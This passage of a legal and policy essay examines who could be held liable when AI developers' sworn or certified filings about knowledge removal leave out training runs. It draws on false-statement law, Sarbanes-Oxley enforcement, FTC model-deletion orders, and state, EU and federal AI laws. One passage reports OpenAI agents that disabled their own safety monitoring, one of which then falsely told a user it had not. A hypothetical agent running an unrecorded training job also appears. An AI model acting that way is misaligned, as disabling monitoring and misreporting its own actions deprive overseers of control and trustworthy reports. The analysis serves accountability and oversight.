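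The signer in Case B remembered the failed attempts, so a knowledge qualifier would not support a claim of ignorance about them. The dispute is about what the signer thought the rules required. If the signer honestly believed the rules did not cover failed attempts, prosecutors would struggle to prove a knowing and willful lie. If the signer had read a form that expressly mentioned failed attempts, thinking them unimportant would be no excuse. Jurors could find the attempts material because omitting them makes the one setting that passed its test look more reliable than it was. A prosecutor might still decline a case about a discarded job that contributed nothing to the released model.

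In Case C, as under section 906, the unqualified statement is false but the signer is innocent. Whether the project manager is liable depends on why he or she did not pass on the contractor's message. Forgetting to do so is not an offence. If the manager held it back so that the filing would be wrong, prosecutors can use 18 U.S.C. 2, under which a person who willfully causes an innocent colleague to commit a criminal act can be treated as having committed it. A false sub-certification might be a separate offence, even though it goes only to the employer. Tao's statement was also made to his employer, on a university form, and his conviction failed for lack of materiality.

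The qualifier could matter for one kind of signer, someone with no opinion about whether the list is complete. Suppose the officer in Case C was in that position and signed because the deadline had arrived. A statement qualified by "based on my knowledge" would be true but uninformative. If the unqualified sentence were sworn, a prosecutor could argue that it is something the officer "does not believe to be true", since the officer had formed no belief. That argument fits perjury better than section 1001, which requires the government to show that the signer knew the statement was false.

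Nobody can have lied about the run in Case D, but an AI agent started it and the company's software logged it, which raises the question of whose knowledge counts.

The signer's guilt depends on what the signer knew, but it is less clear whose knowledge counts when the company is charged. A corporation can be guilty through an employee who commits a crime in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Boston went further and let a jury treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find criminal intent by combining innocent information held by different employees. Even the Boston approach counts only what people know, so courts would have to extend it considerably to include a log entry nobody had read or information an AI agent had about its own actions. Section 1001 applies to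 persons, including companies, so the agent itself cannot commit the offence.

Asking the agent may not help the signer find out. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent had been told not to send messages during a search, and it treated that instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another, assigned to migrate a program, removed the program's connection to the monitoring system and then falsely told the user it had not. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

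Neither incident involved an unrecorded training run, but an agent that misreports one change to a system could misreport another. A signer who asked the agent in Case D whether it had trained anything, and believed a false "no", would be innocent under both wordings. Reports like OpenAI's make it less reasonable to trust the agent's answer, but trusting it unreasonably is only negligence. The signer would be willfully blind if they thought it highly probable that agents had run unlisted jobs and deliberately kept staff away from the ledger for that reason.

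### Filings with a state regulator

None of these federal offences would normally apply to documents that go only to a state agency. This leaves a practical gap because the existing safety-framework laws are state laws. The false-statement clauses in California's and New York's AI laws carry civil penalties, so prosecutors would have to charge a general state offence to bring a criminal case.

A suitable New York law makes it a crime to offer a written document for filing with a public office while knowing that it contains a false statement. The crime is a felony if the person intends to defraud the state. Because the person must know the statement is false, Cases C and D would have the same outcomes as under federal law.

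California's perjury law covers written declarations made under penalty of perjury. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. An officer who honestly believed the list was complete should still have a defence. But an officer who signed an unqualified declaration, knowing that nobody had compared the filing with the ledger, would be at greater risk under California law than under section 1001.

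## What must AI developers already swear to or certify?

A few companies have sworn under penalty of perjury that they destroyed AI models, under orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. These orders are the closest precedent for an attestation about knowledge removal, because in both cases the regulator depends on a company's account of what it did to its own models. Most AI legislation since then instead forbids developers to mislead the public or a regulator and fines the company if it does, without requiring any executive to swear to anything.

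### Sworn statements that a model is gone

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the order covered the data and any algorithms or equations that came even partly from it.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. It also alleged that the company had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* (2021), Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and owed no money unless it broke the FTC's order.

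In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum agreed to destroy three kinds of material and to confirm each destruction in a written statement to the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury. It had 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to destroy "face embeddings", the strings of numbers its software had derived from people's faces, unless the user had consented to them. The 90-day deadline also applied to any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. If another law required the company to keep something, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, the statement had to describe the material and name the legal obligation. The company then had to send another sworn statement once it had destroyed that material.

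The promise is harder to keep than it looks because it covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the photos. If engineers had started a new model from an old one's weights, the new model would probably count as developed partly with the photos, whatever data it was later trained on. To swear truthfully that every such model was gone, someone needed to know which weights each training run had started from. A run ledger holds that information, but the order did not require one. It only required the company to keep all records necessary to show compliance.

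The order also did not specify who had to swear to a statement. It required a signature, a full name and a title "if applicable", so a mid-level engineer could have signed. The FTC has named officers in other cases. Its 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook requires Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that Facebook is following its new privacy programme. The FTC warned that a false certification would expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties.

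In May 2022 Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed the compliance report due a year after the order, sworn by its chief executive, Doug Aley. The report's only sentence on deletion says the company had sent the required statements on time. It doesn't say how many models the company destroyed, or how. Aley also swore, without a knowledge qualifier, that the technology Paravision sells "was not trained on any Covered Information collected through the Ever application". That claim covers the training history of everything the company sold, so one forgotten fine-tune on old Ever photos would have made it false.

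The FTC could check by demanding further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, and by interviewing employees who agreed to talk. The compliance report gives no sign that anyone outside the company had examined the deletion. Any prosecution over a statement of this kind has attracted little notice. An inspection would also have been difficult because, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, the company said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the FTC finalised the settlement. Once a model has been deleted, testers can only search for surviving copies, whereas they can still question a model that has had knowledge removed.

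In 2022 the government reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over allegations that their weight-loss app had collected information from children without their parents' consent. The companies paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc and WW International Inc*, and a court approved the order that March, according to the FTC. The order gave the companies 90 days to destroy any model developed even partly with the children's data and to swear that they had done so, according to a law firm newsletter that quotes the clause, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

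However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* points out that the government had not alleged that the companies had trained anything on that data. Nobody had identified a model to delete, so a sworn statement could be true even if the companies had destroyed nothing, and the FTC had no list of models to compare it with. The order was more exacting about the children's accounts. The companies had to describe how they had notified parents and give the number of accounts involved, which an investigator could check against the companies' records.

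The remedy has since lost favour at the FTC. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day, the FTC published a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

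Clarifai deleted the photos even though the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. Nine days later, it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The recipient could matter because section 1001 covers statements to Congress only in limited settings, such as a committee's investigation. The statement about the models may therefore have weaker legal backing, even though models are harder for an outsider to trace than a set of photos.

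Private lawsuits can also lead companies to promise to delete data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and the copies it made from them, except any it must preserve as evidence. It does not require the company to destroy or retrain a model, so Anthropic could comply fully without revealing anything about its training runs.

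### How California added a perjury clause and dropped it

California came close to making AI executives swear that their companies complied with safety rules. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to developers of the largest models. Early versions would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division and required each developer to send it an annual certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers that could rule out hazardous capabilities in a model could also claim an exemption from the bill's main duties, but they had to swear to the basis for that conclusion.

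Investors and startup founders attacked the clause. In June 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator organised an open letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener replied in July that this was false. He argued that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so nobody would go to prison for an honest mistake or a failure of foresight. The bill also let developers correct a good-faith error about the exemption if they reported it promptly.

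Wiener was right about the claim in the letter, but other critics objected more persuasively that a developer claiming the exemption might have to swear to a prediction about a model it had not yet trained. Models often turn out to have abilities that nobody expected, so a cautious officer could reasonably hesitate to sign such a prediction under California's strict rule on unqualified sworn statements. A list of training runs is easier to swear to because the runs have already happened.

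In August 2024 Wiener removed the perjury clause and the new state office. He said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that civil penalties would be enough to deter lying to the government. The final text would still have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state attorney general. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials he or she had reviewed.

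Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody has tested this arrangement. To sign truthfully, the officer in the virology example would have had to state that he or she had read the filing but had not opened the run ledger. Rather than admit this, many officers would probably have opened the ledger before signing.

### Fines for false statements

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and does not require an officer to certify compliance. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

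New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited knowingly false statements and omissions in a developer's safety documents, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law and cut the penalties by 90%.

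Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask developers of general-purpose models for documents or information, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them for a bad answer. The table compares these laws with the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| Law | Who is liable | What breaks the rule | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
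| California SB 53 | Large developers | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | None stated, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
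| EU AI Act | The company that provides the model | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a Commission request | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer | An inaccurate statement or a false impression in a model report | Knowledge, with the same exception as in California | $1 million per violation per day |

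All four provisions impose penalties only on the company, although general criminal laws may still apply to the executive who approved the statement.

The three laws already enacted are stricter about carelessness than criminal law is. California excuses a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. Suppose the company in the virology example publicly claims that its filing lists every training run. In Case C, where a project manager failed to pass on news of a contractor's fine-tune, the signer has committed no crime. But the company could still have to pay if the missing run was material, because it made the claim without checking the filing against its own ledger.

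But SB 53 applies only when the developer makes a statement. A developer that never mentions its later fine-tuning has probably not violated this clause, unless the omission makes another of its statements misleading. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every developer that trains a model above a set amount of computing power, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

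The European rule fits omitted runs better because it penalizes incomplete answers. The Commission must specify the information it wants in its request, so a developer cannot easily argue that it had no duty to disclose a run. If the Commission asked for every training run since the removal began, leaving out any of the four runs would make the answer incomplete. The company in Case D would struggle to deny negligence because its own software logged the AI agent's run. The answer would also have to include the discarded attempts in Case B, although the Commission must consider how serious a violation is when it sets a fine. A company that answers through its lawyers remains fully responsible for what they leave out.

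However, developers don't need to have such a list unless the Commission asks for one. The Act's standing rules require them to keep technical documentation that describes how they trained a model. For the most capable models, this must include adaptations such as fine-tuning. A general description of the fine-tuning could meet that requirement without naming each run.

The penalties also differ greatly in size. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a first violation in California or New York.

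Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor who compared a filing with the run ledger could find an omitted run even if everyone at the company had forgotten it.

### Who signs under the federal bills?

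The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. Developers could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report or "convey a false impression". The second prohibition could cover statements that are accurate but misleading. The defendants in *Bronston* and *Thompson* escaped or challenged their convictions on the ground that their statements were of this kind.

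The ban applies only to subjects that the report must cover, and a list of training runs is not one of them. The report must describe any "substantial modification", but the bill defines this as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. The report must also describe risk assessments, their results and other steps taken under the company's safety framework. The company in Case A would give a false impression if it reported the knowledge removal as one of those steps and hid the fine-tune that reversed it. The company in Case B would have to report its failed attempts only if it had formally assessed the resulting models for catastrophic risk.

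The bill would require signatures from outside auditors and verifiers, but not from the developer's officers. Each large developer would have an annual audit of whether it was following its framework, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough, and the verifier's lead partner would certify that its report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". That certification is not limited to what the partner knows, although elsewhere the bill forbids only knowing misrepresentations and omissions by verifiers. The bill sets no fine for breaking that rule, but a verifier that did so could lose its licence.

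This division of responsibility is odd because the person who vouches for completeness works outside the company and may not know what to ask for. Verifiers would have to report any limits on their access to records, but one who didn't think to ask for the run ledger could still, in good faith, certify a report that left out runs.

The bill is stricter about the report that the largest developers must write to the Commerce Department after each assessment, covering the verifier's findings. A "material misrepresentation or omission" in this report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per day, and the penalty clause does not require proof that the company knew of it. The penalty for false information in a developer's registration statement is $10,000 per day.

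The draft's prison terms applied to people who disobeyed emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully broke the order, or directed someone else to break it, could face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The orders would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model as well, so an executive who ordered a secret fine-tune of a suspended model could be punished for the run itself. If the executive then lied about it in a report to the Commerce Department, prosecutors could also use section 1001.

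By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. None had become law. One of them, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk disclosure and auditing.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. That requirement would make it easier to prove that a run omitted from removal documentation was material. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who could see the scheduling software could check the runs it had recorded without relying on anyone's signed list.

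### Voluntary promises and copies of Sarbanes-Oxley

Some companies have accepted parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley model without a law requiring them to. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

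Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the accord relies on internal controls and outside auditors. But Sarbanes-Oxley requires a company's officers to certify the controls, and they can face punishment for a false certification. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks a commitment may suffer little beyond bad publicity. Section 1001 applies, though, if the company lies to a federal agency about keeping a commitment.

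*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* argues for adding the personal liability that AI disclosures lack. Senator Ron Wyden proposed something similar in 2019 in the Mind Your Own Business Act, a privacy bill that Congress never passed. The bill would have made companies assess their algorithms for accuracy and bias. Large companies would also have had to send the FTC an annual report on data protection, certified by the chief executive and the heads of privacy and information security. The bill copied the two maximum prison terms in section 906 and tied the fines partly to the executive's pay.

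## How often have executives been punished for false Sarbanes-Oxley certifications?

Few executives have gone to prison over a false certification. Prosecutors have convicted hundreds of senior managers of corporate fraud since 2002, but almost always under laws that apply whether or not anyone signed a certification. In the best-known trial under section 906, whose prison terms Senator Wyden's bill copied, the jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, a founder of the hospital company HealthSouth.

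### The HealthSouth fraud

HealthSouth, based in Birmingham, Alabama, ran rehabilitation hospitals and outpatient clinics in all 50 states. Scrushy was its chairman and, for nearly all of its history, its chief executive. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, alleges that the company often earned less than Wall Street expected and that, from 1996, its officers made up the difference with false entries. By 2003, the entries had added about $2.7 billion in fictitious income.

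HealthSouth's accountants inflated profits on paper by altering an estimate. Hospitals bill insurers for more than they expect to collect, then subtract the expected shortfall from their revenue. The accountants changed the figures for that shortfall and balanced the books with matching false entries for cash, equipment and other assets. They mostly avoided the accounts of clinics that state regulators required to have separate audits. Staff called the gap in earnings the "hole" and the false entries "dirt", according to the Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003).

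Sarbanes-Oxley became law on 30 July 2002, about two weeks before HealthSouth filed its next quarterly report. The company's finance chief, Weston Smith, had helped falsify its accounts for years. William Owens, a friend and fellow executive, later testified that Smith came to him in August, very upset, and said he couldn't sign the new certification and was quitting. Smith signed it anyway, certifying a report that overstated the company's cash by more than $300 million and total assets by about $1.5 billion. He left the finance job that month for another senior post at HealthSouth.

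The indictment alleges that Scrushy kept his officers signing by offering them money, appealing to their loyalty, telling them that the false figures could shrink over time, and reminding them that they had already broken the law. The last argument would work on anyone who has to sign repeatedly, because an officer who has attested to one false list of training runs can't file a correct one the next year without exposing the earlier lie.

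Smith was the first to tell the government about the fraud. On 19 March 2003, seven days after the investigation into HealthSouth's finances began, the Justice Department announced that he would plead guilty to charges including false certification. The department believed this was the first such charge in the country. Owens, who had also served as finance chief, pleaded guilty a week later to charges that also included false certification. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs eventually pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud.

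A judge sentenced Smith to 27 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.5 million. Although he had come forward first, his sentence was the longest in the case up to then, according to American Medical News' *Ex-HealthSouth CFO sentenced* (2005). Owens later received five years. In a separate civil case, a court permanently barred Smith from serving as an officer or director of a public company (SEC, *William T. Owens and Weston L. Smith*).

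### Why the jury acquitted Scrushy

Scrushy was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. Prosecutors charged him with 85 counts in November 2003, reduced these to 58 in a new indictment that added perjury and obstruction of justice, and sent 36 to the jury. The five former finance chiefs testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*.

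Alabama Public Radio's *Scrushy found not guilty* (2005) reported that the defence blamed the fraud on Scrushy's aides, including those five men. His lawyers argued that the aides had hidden the fraud from him and were now accusing him to get lighter sentences. Scrushy did not testify. On 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on every count, including false certification.

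The certification charge against Scrushy failed for the same reason as the others. To convict him, the jury had to find that he knew the report was false, and a jury that believed this would probably have convicted him of fraud as well. Timothy Hoeffner, a securities lawyer, made that point in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Another lawyer told the paper that prosecutors had brought too many charges and that jurors would have struggled to focus on the certification in a 37-page verdict form.

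The verdict is therefore weak evidence that section 906 is harder to prove than fraud. But it does show that a signature does little to prove an executive knew a report was false. After certifying the report, Scrushy couldn't deny responsibility for it, but he could still claim that his subordinates had deceived him.

He did less well in civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2007 he agreed to pay $81 million to settle the SEC's case, and in 2009 an Alabama judge found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion.

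A prosecutor in Case A, where the signer hid a fine-tune that restored the virology knowledge, could face the same defence. The run ledger would prove that the fine-tune took place, but not that the signer knew about it. If the only evidence that the signer knew came from employees who had helped to hide the run and wanted leniency, a jury might not believe them. The defence would find it much harder to explain away a written order to leave the run out of the filing.

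### Counting the criminal cases

Nobody appears to have published a complete count of section 906 charges and convictions up to 2026. The best early figures come from the Corporate Fraud Task Force, which President George W. Bush created in July 2002. The Department of Justice's *President's Corporate Fraud Task Force Marks Five Years of Ensuring Corporate Integrity* (2007) reports 1,236 corporate fraud convictions by July 2007, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 chief financial officers. The task force said it had used section 906 but did not say how often. It reported charging more than 50 people under the Act's new securities fraud offence, 18 U.S.C. 1348.

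Plourd (2007), writing for the magazine CFO, reported that only three finance chiefs, or about 6% of the 53, had been convicted of violating Sarbanes-Oxley directly. Smith and Owens are probably among the three, which would mean HealthSouth accounts for most of them.

There is no sign that any of the 1,236 convictions depended on the new offence. Smith's securities fraud charge carried the same 10-year maximum as his certification charge, and he also faced a conspiracy charge, so prosecutors could have sent him to prison for just as long without section 906.

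The comparison is slightly misleading, though, because many of those defendants could not have violated section 906. Some committed insider trading or manipulated energy markets, neither of which requires a false company report. Others committed their frauds before certifications existed. Enron had collapsed by then, and Bernard Ebbers, who received 25 years for the WorldCom fraud, had resigned as chief executive in April 2002.

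Cases that arose entirely after 2002 are a better test, and section 906 charges seem to have stayed rare in those too. Madigan (2006), in *SOX*, counted "just a handful of cases" in court under the whole Act. Prosecutors applied section 906 narrowly in a later indictment, unsealed around March 2014. According to the law firm Stinson Leonard Street, the defendant allegedly filed one report with a certification that the named finance chief had not signed, and later personally signed a false certification. Prosecutors charged only the later certification under section 906, and charged the forged one under the Act's securities fraud offence.

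The firm suggested that section 906 may apply only to the person who signs. Prosecutors had taken a broader view with Scrushy, whom they accused of certifying falsely himself and causing others to do so. If a law on removal documentation punished only the signer, prosecutors would need another charge for an engineer or manager who deliberately gave the signer a false list.

More generally, *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study in the Texas Law Review, describes a decade in which both companies and individuals became less likely to face criminal liability, while fines on companies grew. Buell (2024), in *Limits of Individual Prosecutions*, quotes a senator complaining after the 2008 financial crisis that prosecutors had charged very few senior Wall Street officers, and notes that the same Senate committee held another hearing on corporate accountability in December 2023.

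### Why prosecutors rarely use section 906

False certification overlaps with other crimes, which explains much of the enforcement record. An officer who knowingly certifies false accounts has usually committed securities, mail or wire fraud too. *New Crimes and Punishments* (Dervan, 2011) recounts that the same Act raised the maximum sentence for mail and wire fraud from five years to 20. Section 906 therefore added an offence with no higher maximum sentence than existing ones.

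Charging a new offence is also risky for prosecutors, because nobody knows how judges will interpret it. Akin Gump's *Department of Justice has a big new stick* (2007) gave this as a reason why prosecutors had been slow to use section 1348, which has a maximum sentence of 25 years, five more than the familiar fraud offences. The longer maximum may not have seemed worth an appeal over untested wording, especially since federal sentencing guidelines treated the various fraud offences alike. This reasoning applies more strongly to section 906, which doesn't offer the extra five years.

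The overlap with existing fraud charges would be smaller for AI developers. Hiding a training run from a safety regulator doesn't by itself cheat anyone out of money, so those charges might not apply unless the company had also misled investors or customers. Prosecutors could still use section 1001 against a lie to a federal agency, but not against a filing that went only to a state. They might therefore use a specific offence for false AI training disclosures more than they have used section 906, even if the wording were similar.

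Proving knowledge is the other large obstacle, and it affects the older charges as well. In 2009 a jury acquitted two hedge-fund managers from the investment bank Bear Stearns in the first major fraud trial of the financial crisis. Afterwards officials doubted that they could persuade juries in complicated financial cases, according to David Cardona, a former FBI official who thought such cases "better left to regulators". *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used* (2012), which is based on Cardona's interview with the Wall Street Journal, goes too far in calling the false-certification charge "totally unused", given the HealthSouth pleas.

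Plea bargains make the numbers harder to interpret. Plourd reported that more than 75% of the task force's convictions came from plea deals. A prosecutor can threaten a section 906 charge, then drop it in exchange for a guilty plea to a different charge. The threat would have helped secure the plea, but the conviction would be recorded under another law.

In 2007 the Justice Department offered a more flattering explanation for the small number of prosecutions, saying that section 906 had produced an "enormous deterrent effect", though it gave no evidence. Prosecutions would be rare if the threat of prison had frightened executives into honesty, but also if prosecutors had found the offence unnecessary, so we can't tell from the count whether the law deterred false certifications.

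The HealthSouth case gives some support to both views. The new certification alarmed Smith enough that he talked of quitting, which the older fraud laws had apparently not led him to do during his years of falsifying accounts. But he still signed, and the fraud went on for seven more months.

### Civil cases over certifications

The SEC can also bring civil cases under Rule 13a-14, which requires the section 302 certification. It can seek fines and ask a court to bar an officer from running public companies, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

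For years it was unclear whether a false certification violated the certification rule. The SEC sued Angelo Mozilo, chief executive of the mortgage lender Countrywide, and its finance chief over three years of annual reports. In 2010 a federal judge in Los Angeles rejected the certification claim. The order, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011), followed a 2008 Chicago decision in holding that a false certification was not an independent violation. The SEC's fraud claims survived, and Mozilo settled them for $67.5 million just before trial.

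The federal appeals court for the western states took the opposite view in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016). The SEC had accused Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a California water-treatment company, of reporting revenue that the company had not properly earned. A trial judge cleared both men, but the appeals court ordered a new trial. It held that Rule 13a-14 requires officers to certify truthfully, not merely to file a signed form, so the SEC could sue over the certification itself.

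The SEC has seldom punished executives for false Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025), the most thorough count available, found almost no certification cases against officers of the large US companies in the S&P 500. Steinberg and Steinberg's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), reports fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under the certification rule from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone.

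Most of the officers in certification cases worked for small companies, and the SEC almost always added the claim to a larger fraud case. Since the rule took effect, the SEC has apparently brought only one case based on a knowingly false certification alone, and none based on a careless one alone. The Steinbergs consider this a waste, because they read the rule as covering negligence as well as deliberate lies, and they blame an SEC policy choice. An SEC lawyer might answer that pursuing an officer who can prove an honest mistake is a poor use of limited staff. Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) also observed that the agency seemed uninterested in certifications that were only technically inaccurate.

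Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a complaint in which the SEC alleged that a chief executive named Kushner had signed both a filing and its certification without reading either. The filing contained wildly inaccurate accounts and forged auditors' reports. Posner pointed out that the SEC could use the same charge against executives whose conduct was far less extreme.

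The other case, from 2014, concerned QSGI, a company that resold computer equipment. According to Mondaq (2014), the SEC accused its chief executive and finance chief of falsely certifying both that they had evaluated the company's financial controls and that they had told the auditors about every significant weakness. The SEC said the two men had hidden from the auditors both improper accounting and problems with inventory records.

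The QSGI case is the closer parallel to an omitted run. In Case C, the signer could truthfully vouch for the list "based on my knowledge". But if the signer also certified that the company had checked its list against the ledger, when nobody had, that statement would be the violation under the SEC's approach to QSGI. The regulator would not have to prove that the signer knew of any particular missing run.

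### SEC enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC's current leaders say they want to punish individuals rather than bring large numbers of cases. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency filed 456 actions, of which 303 were standalone cases, meaning they did not follow from an earlier conviction or order. About two-thirds of the standalone cases charged at least one individual, according to the SEC's account in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC also obtained orders barring 119 people from serving as officers or directors.

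The total fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, with 235 standalone cases, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The share of standalone cases that charged individuals stayed at two-thirds, so the number of such cases fell from about 200 to about 160, despite the emphasis on personal accountability. Cases over fraudulent sales of securities and cases against investment advisers dominated the list, and neither kind usually involves a Sarbanes-Oxley certification.

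Cases against public companies, which are the most likely to involve certifying officers, fell much further. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reported only 16 actions against such companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2026, down from 56 the year before and the fewest since the underlying database began in 2010. Half concerned company reporting and disclosure. The share of actions naming individuals was higher than in any of the previous ten years, but with only 16 actions, the number of people named was still small.

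WilmerHale warns companies not to relax, because the SEC's leaders want staff to open more cases and regard the past year as a starting point. Even so, the figures show how much a certification regime depends on the priorities of whoever runs the agency, since the certification rules did not weaken between 2025 and 2026.

### Taking back pay from innocent officers

Under Section 304 of the Act, an officer can lose money without having lied. When a company has to correct its published accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or share awards they received in the 12 months after the company first published the false accounts. They must also hand over their profits from selling company shares in that period.

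Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't specify whose misconduct can trigger repayment. In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million, without accusing him of taking part in the company's fraud or knowing about it. Jenkins argued that the law could not punish him for other people's wrongdoing, but the judge let the case proceed, and in 2011 he agreed to return $2.8 million. The court in *Jensen* later confirmed that the SEC can recover pay from officers who have done nothing wrong.

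Only the SEC can enforce section 304, so shareholders cannot sue when the agency chooses not to. In 2022 the SEC adopted another rule that requires listed companies to recover incentive pay from their executives after an accounting correction, again without proof of fault. That rule covers only the pay above what the executives would have earned under the correct figures.

This is the part of the Sarbanes-Oxley system that would affect the signers in Cases C and D. Both could lose a bonus if the developer had to correct its filing, even though neither committed a crime. That gives an officer a financial reason to look in the ledger even when ignorance would be a complete defence in court. It could also tempt the company not to admit that a correction was needed.

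### Why a signature does not prove intent

Investors who lose money in a fraud can sue the officers themselves, and many have argued that a false certification is evidence of dishonesty. Courts have mostly rejected this argument. The leading decision is *Garfield v. NDC Health Corp.* (2006), in which shareholders sued a company that supplied information systems to pharmacies and hospitals. They alleged that the company had inflated its revenue, and cited the officers' signed certifications as evidence of intent.

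Before investors in such cases can demand internal documents, federal law requires them to set out specific facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant meant to deceive or was severely reckless. The appeals court in Atlanta reasoned that if a certification were enough, investors could meet this requirement whenever a company made an accounting error, because every public company's chief executive and finance chief sign certifications. The signature supports the inference only if the signer had reason to suspect a problem, for example because of glaring irregularities or other "red flags". The federal appeals courts whose territories include Texas and California have since followed this reasoning.

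The same logic would apply to AI developers. If every developer must file an attestation, honest and dishonest officers will sign identical statements, so a court will not be able to tell them apart by the signature alone. An investigator would need other evidence, such as an engineer's email warning that the filing omitted four training runs.

### What happened to managers whom regulators named

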